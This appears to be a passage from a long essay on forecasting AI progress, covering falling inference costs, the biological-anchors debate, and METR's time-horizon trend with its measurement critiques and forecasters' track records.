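Training compute is part of the cost of creating an AI system. The cost of using one has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

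If chips delivered 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, other factors must have cut costs almost ninefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, attributes it to competition, better algorithms and better hardware. Companies also charge a premium when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

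Buyers who use models for real work may see none of this progress. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices for the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before they answer and so use more tokens, the pieces of text that companies charge for. Zhu's quality adjustment is fragile. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the training data greatly changed the rate of price decline, though it barely changed the ranking of models.

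The gap between halving and a 13-fold fall exists partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu tracks the market as a whole. Someone who wants last year's abilities can buy them for very little, but most customers move on to better models and harder tasks. For forecasting, the 13-fold figure is good evidence that an ability spreads quickly once it exists, but it is little help in predicting when the next one will arrive.

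### Do the anchors constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computation a brain or evolution used is almost no guide to how much engineers will need, because they won't build intelligence in the same way. He thought the requirement depends on what engineers know at the time, and that a new idea could reduce it by a factor that no smooth trend for algorithms would capture. He treated Moravec's forecasts as an early case of the same mistake, and expected AI well before 2050.

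Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He valued the report mainly as a loose bound on how late AI was likely to come, and did not rely on it for a precise year. He argued that if even very wasteful training methods become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will take longer. He accepted that better ideas could bring AI sooner.

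Karnofsky's defence is sound, but a limit on how late AI will arrive does not support the 10 percent chance Cotra gave to AI arriving before 2031. Readers also used her median of 2052 as a forecast, not as a limit. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but events have so far fit Cotra's reasoning better, since AI improved through larger training runs and steady gains in algorithms, without the break Yudkowsky thought likely. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky's argument allowed for this, because he expected AI early if either the existing methods worked quickly or researchers found better ones.

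The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist complained that the model was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. With Cotra's doubling times, chips account for 0.4 of the 1.3 doublings a year, and half of the total once spending stops growing. The complaint therefore has some force for dates after about 2040, but little for the 2020s, when companies could make up for slow chips by buying more. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost in passing, that little evidence supported the rate for algorithms, and this turned out to be the more damaging criticism.

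According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the related criticism that Cotra's model was too confident, because she gave a wide distribution for the training compute required but single values for the rates of growth. The effect of an error in the estimate of the compute required also depends on the growth rate, as it did in Moravec's forecast. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by nearly eight years at Cotra's 1.3 doublings a year, but by only three at the 3.4 a year that Crox found. It would move by 17 years if only chips improved, at their recent rate.

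## METR's time horizon: an exponential trend in what AI can do

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete. This measures ability itself, which growth in the chips, spending and algorithms that go into AI does not show. The researchers, at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People often call this trend a Moore's law for AI agents, the systems that work through a task step by step on their own.

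### Timing people, then testing models

The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Most of the rest take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research problems set at eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, though the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks.

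Twelve leading models, from GPT-2 of 2019 to OpenAI's o3 of 2025, then tried each task about eight times. The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded. For each model the team fitted a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days.

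o3's horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long o3 works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

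### From an hour to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. A new employee needs about that long to start being useful, so they reasoned that an AI system with this horizon might pick up the background to a job as a person does. Starting from one hour, that takes

log₂(167) = 7.4 doublings,

or 52 months at seven months each and 30 months at four. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when it came out in February 2025, so the first rate gives June 2029 and the second August 2027. The team's own central estimate was mid-2029. They noticed, however, that o3 lay well above the long-run line, and that the trend since 2024 alone would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

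METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave more support to the faster rate. It enlarged the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the two figures in the first row share their early data. The change in the second row comes partly from lower estimates for old models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Both changes make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Unlike growth in transistor counts, the measured growth in time horizons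 since 2023 therefore depends partly on which tasks METR chooses.

The next models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the results give little information about where it would fail. People had also been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks, because it is expensive to pay experts for days of work on a task they may not finish.

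The range for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, but it affects the forecast less than its width suggests. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach a month-long horizon in about May 2027 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 12 hours, ten months earlier if it was 66 hours, and five months later if it was 5.3 hours. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the May 2027 date by almost a year.

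In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is the recent pace, whereas METR's first published estimate was seven months.

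Progress was weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. This method is much harder to use when nobody can check an answer quickly.

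### How much the unit matters

METR's forecast was in one respect more cautious than Moore's. Moore's 1965 trend line covered six doublings, and he extended it by ten. METR's line from GPT-2 to o3 covers nearly 12, and reaching a time horizon of one working month required only six or seven more. But both forecasts rested on about six years of data, and the number of years a trend has lasted limits how far ahead one can trust it.

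Unlike a transistor count, the length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from METR's own software to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The maintainers fixed one bug in five minutes, while a contractor took 81. Across the problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

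An 18-fold difference is 4.2 doublings, so at the original rate, a forecast of when AI will match a month of an experienced maintainer's work would move about two and a half years later. The doubling time would not change if contractors were slower by the same factor on every task. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. An error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. A bias that grows with task length could be an exception. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the published data don't show whether it did.

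METR also leaves out failed attempts when it times people, which is a problem because its contractors failed more than half the time on many of the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early. That explanation is reasonable, but the measure still lacks a good human benchmark.

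Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the increase from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-5's three hours as a move to tasks "5,400 times" harder, which assumes that each doubling is equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

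Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the start of 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may come from the scale. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the horizon grew from one hour to about 12, doubling every three and a half months. The easy stretch can't explain this growth, because all of it lies beyond that stretch.

### Success half the time, and success nearly always

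Few employers would accept an agent that fails half its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80 percent success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. If they are five times shorter, β in the formula is 0.86, and the formula then gives the horizons at other success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. The table applies both models to o3.

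| Success rate | Horizon from the fitted curve | Horizon with a constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 95 seconds |

The last row is extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99 percent reliability, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

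The 80 percent horizon has doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 percent horizon. If that holds for all success rates, requiring more reliability delays the date when AI can do tasks of a given length but doesn't change the growth rate. At seven months per doubling, the delay relative to the 50 percent horizon is about 16 months for 80 percent reliability and would be four and a half years for 99 percent, so a forecast is of little use unless it states the success rate.

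### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The choice of tasks affects both the length of the time horizon and how fast it grows. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, half as long as on their own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that the time estimates for its easiest problems are too low. They also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

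The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that such tests have misled forecasters about both the level and the slope of the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance in their own research. He puts the 80 percent horizon on that work at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. He estimates that METR's method would have given the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

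METR had not measured those models in this way, so Naam inferred their horizons from scores on other tests. Part of the gap may also come from how task length was measured. If the companies used the time their own staff would need, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold, because people who know the code work 5 to 18 times faster than people who don't. Messy work and tasks that no one could complete might account for much of the remaining gap.

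Naam's evidence on growth is a bigger problem for the trend, because a constant gap would not change the doubling time. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a different rate. But if the gap keeps widening, the chart will have been a forecast of the wrong thing, progress on tasks that a program can score.

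### Past exponentials, and whether this one will level off

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a well-known case for trusting the trend in a 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared the debate about AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when many people dismissed what the doubling time implied because there were still few cases. He argued that people likewise see an AI system make mistakes and conclude that it will never do a person's job, although its present abilities had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier. He thought it would be very surprising if years of consistent improvement suddenly stopped. Extrapolating from METR's chart, he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

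That forecast came true several months early on METR's software tasks, measured at 50 percent success. But the comparison with Covid also supports the sceptics, since every wave of infections levelled off. They expect AI progress to do the same, and think METR's trend line shows the early part of an S-curve.

METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that an S-curve fitted only to its early part can have almost any ceiling, depending on tiny differences in the data. It also tested a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the exponential fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 much better. This is a good reason not to draw a particular S-curve, but it is no reason to expect the exponential to continue, because data from before a bend can't show how far away the bend is.

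Kwa and colleagues write that the trend could slow if training compute grows more slowly. Leading developers have paid for most of the growth in compute by increasing their budgets, which cannot keep outgrowing the economy. Some of the speed-up since 2024 probably came from spending a larger share of those budgets on reinforcement learning, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. But the trend could also speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research.

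Once horizons are long, each increase could also be easier to achieve than the last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) argues that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, while teams routinely split up a month of programming. If agents can do 80-hour tasks, other agents might be able to plan a project of any size and assign them the pieces. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that this would fully work, because writing a plan so complete that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But the more a "one-year task" can be divided, the less it measures beyond the ability to do many shorter tasks. METR already declines to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

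### Extrapolation against judgement

Cotra's forecast is a good test of how to use the trend. In January 2026, she predicted what METR's longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. The table projects that record forward 13 months at three of METR's growth rates.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
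|---|---|---|
| 207 days | All models since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | about 40 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | about 110 hours |

Cotra started from the slowest rate, added a little in case progress had sped up, and forecast a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, though the range for that estimate is wide enough to include the little over six hours that the old trend implied by then. Cotra was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

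Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts predicted costs better when they used more past data, but older data made the time-horizon forecast worse. Relying on the most recent rate is also risky, because it is estimated from few models and similar optimism had proved wrong in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled having seen good arguments for a sudden acceleration, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time in 2025 was about 135 days, which was faster than before but did not amount to a large jump.

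Most other forecasters instead underestimated progress. In Benjamin Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected models to solve only 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

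The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to collect regular forecasts from several hundred specialists. In its early results, only about a quarter of the experts expected AI to have essentially mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030. This is evidence that the experts were too cautious, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have given the right answer. Test scores are poorly suited to exponential extrapolation because they cannot exceed 100 percent.

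Over one or two years, people who extended the recent trend in time horizons made more accurate forecasts than most who relied on judgement, largely because forecasts based on judgement were usually too low. Nobody has been able to compare the two methods over five or ten years, because METR published its chart only in March 2025. METR's forecast of when the horizon will reach one month, which ranged from mid-2028 to mid-2031, is still unresolved.

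Some forecasters no longer expect a constant doubling time. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

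The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier within days because of a single METR estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. At the low end of METR's range, however, progress would be only 30 percent faster than before.
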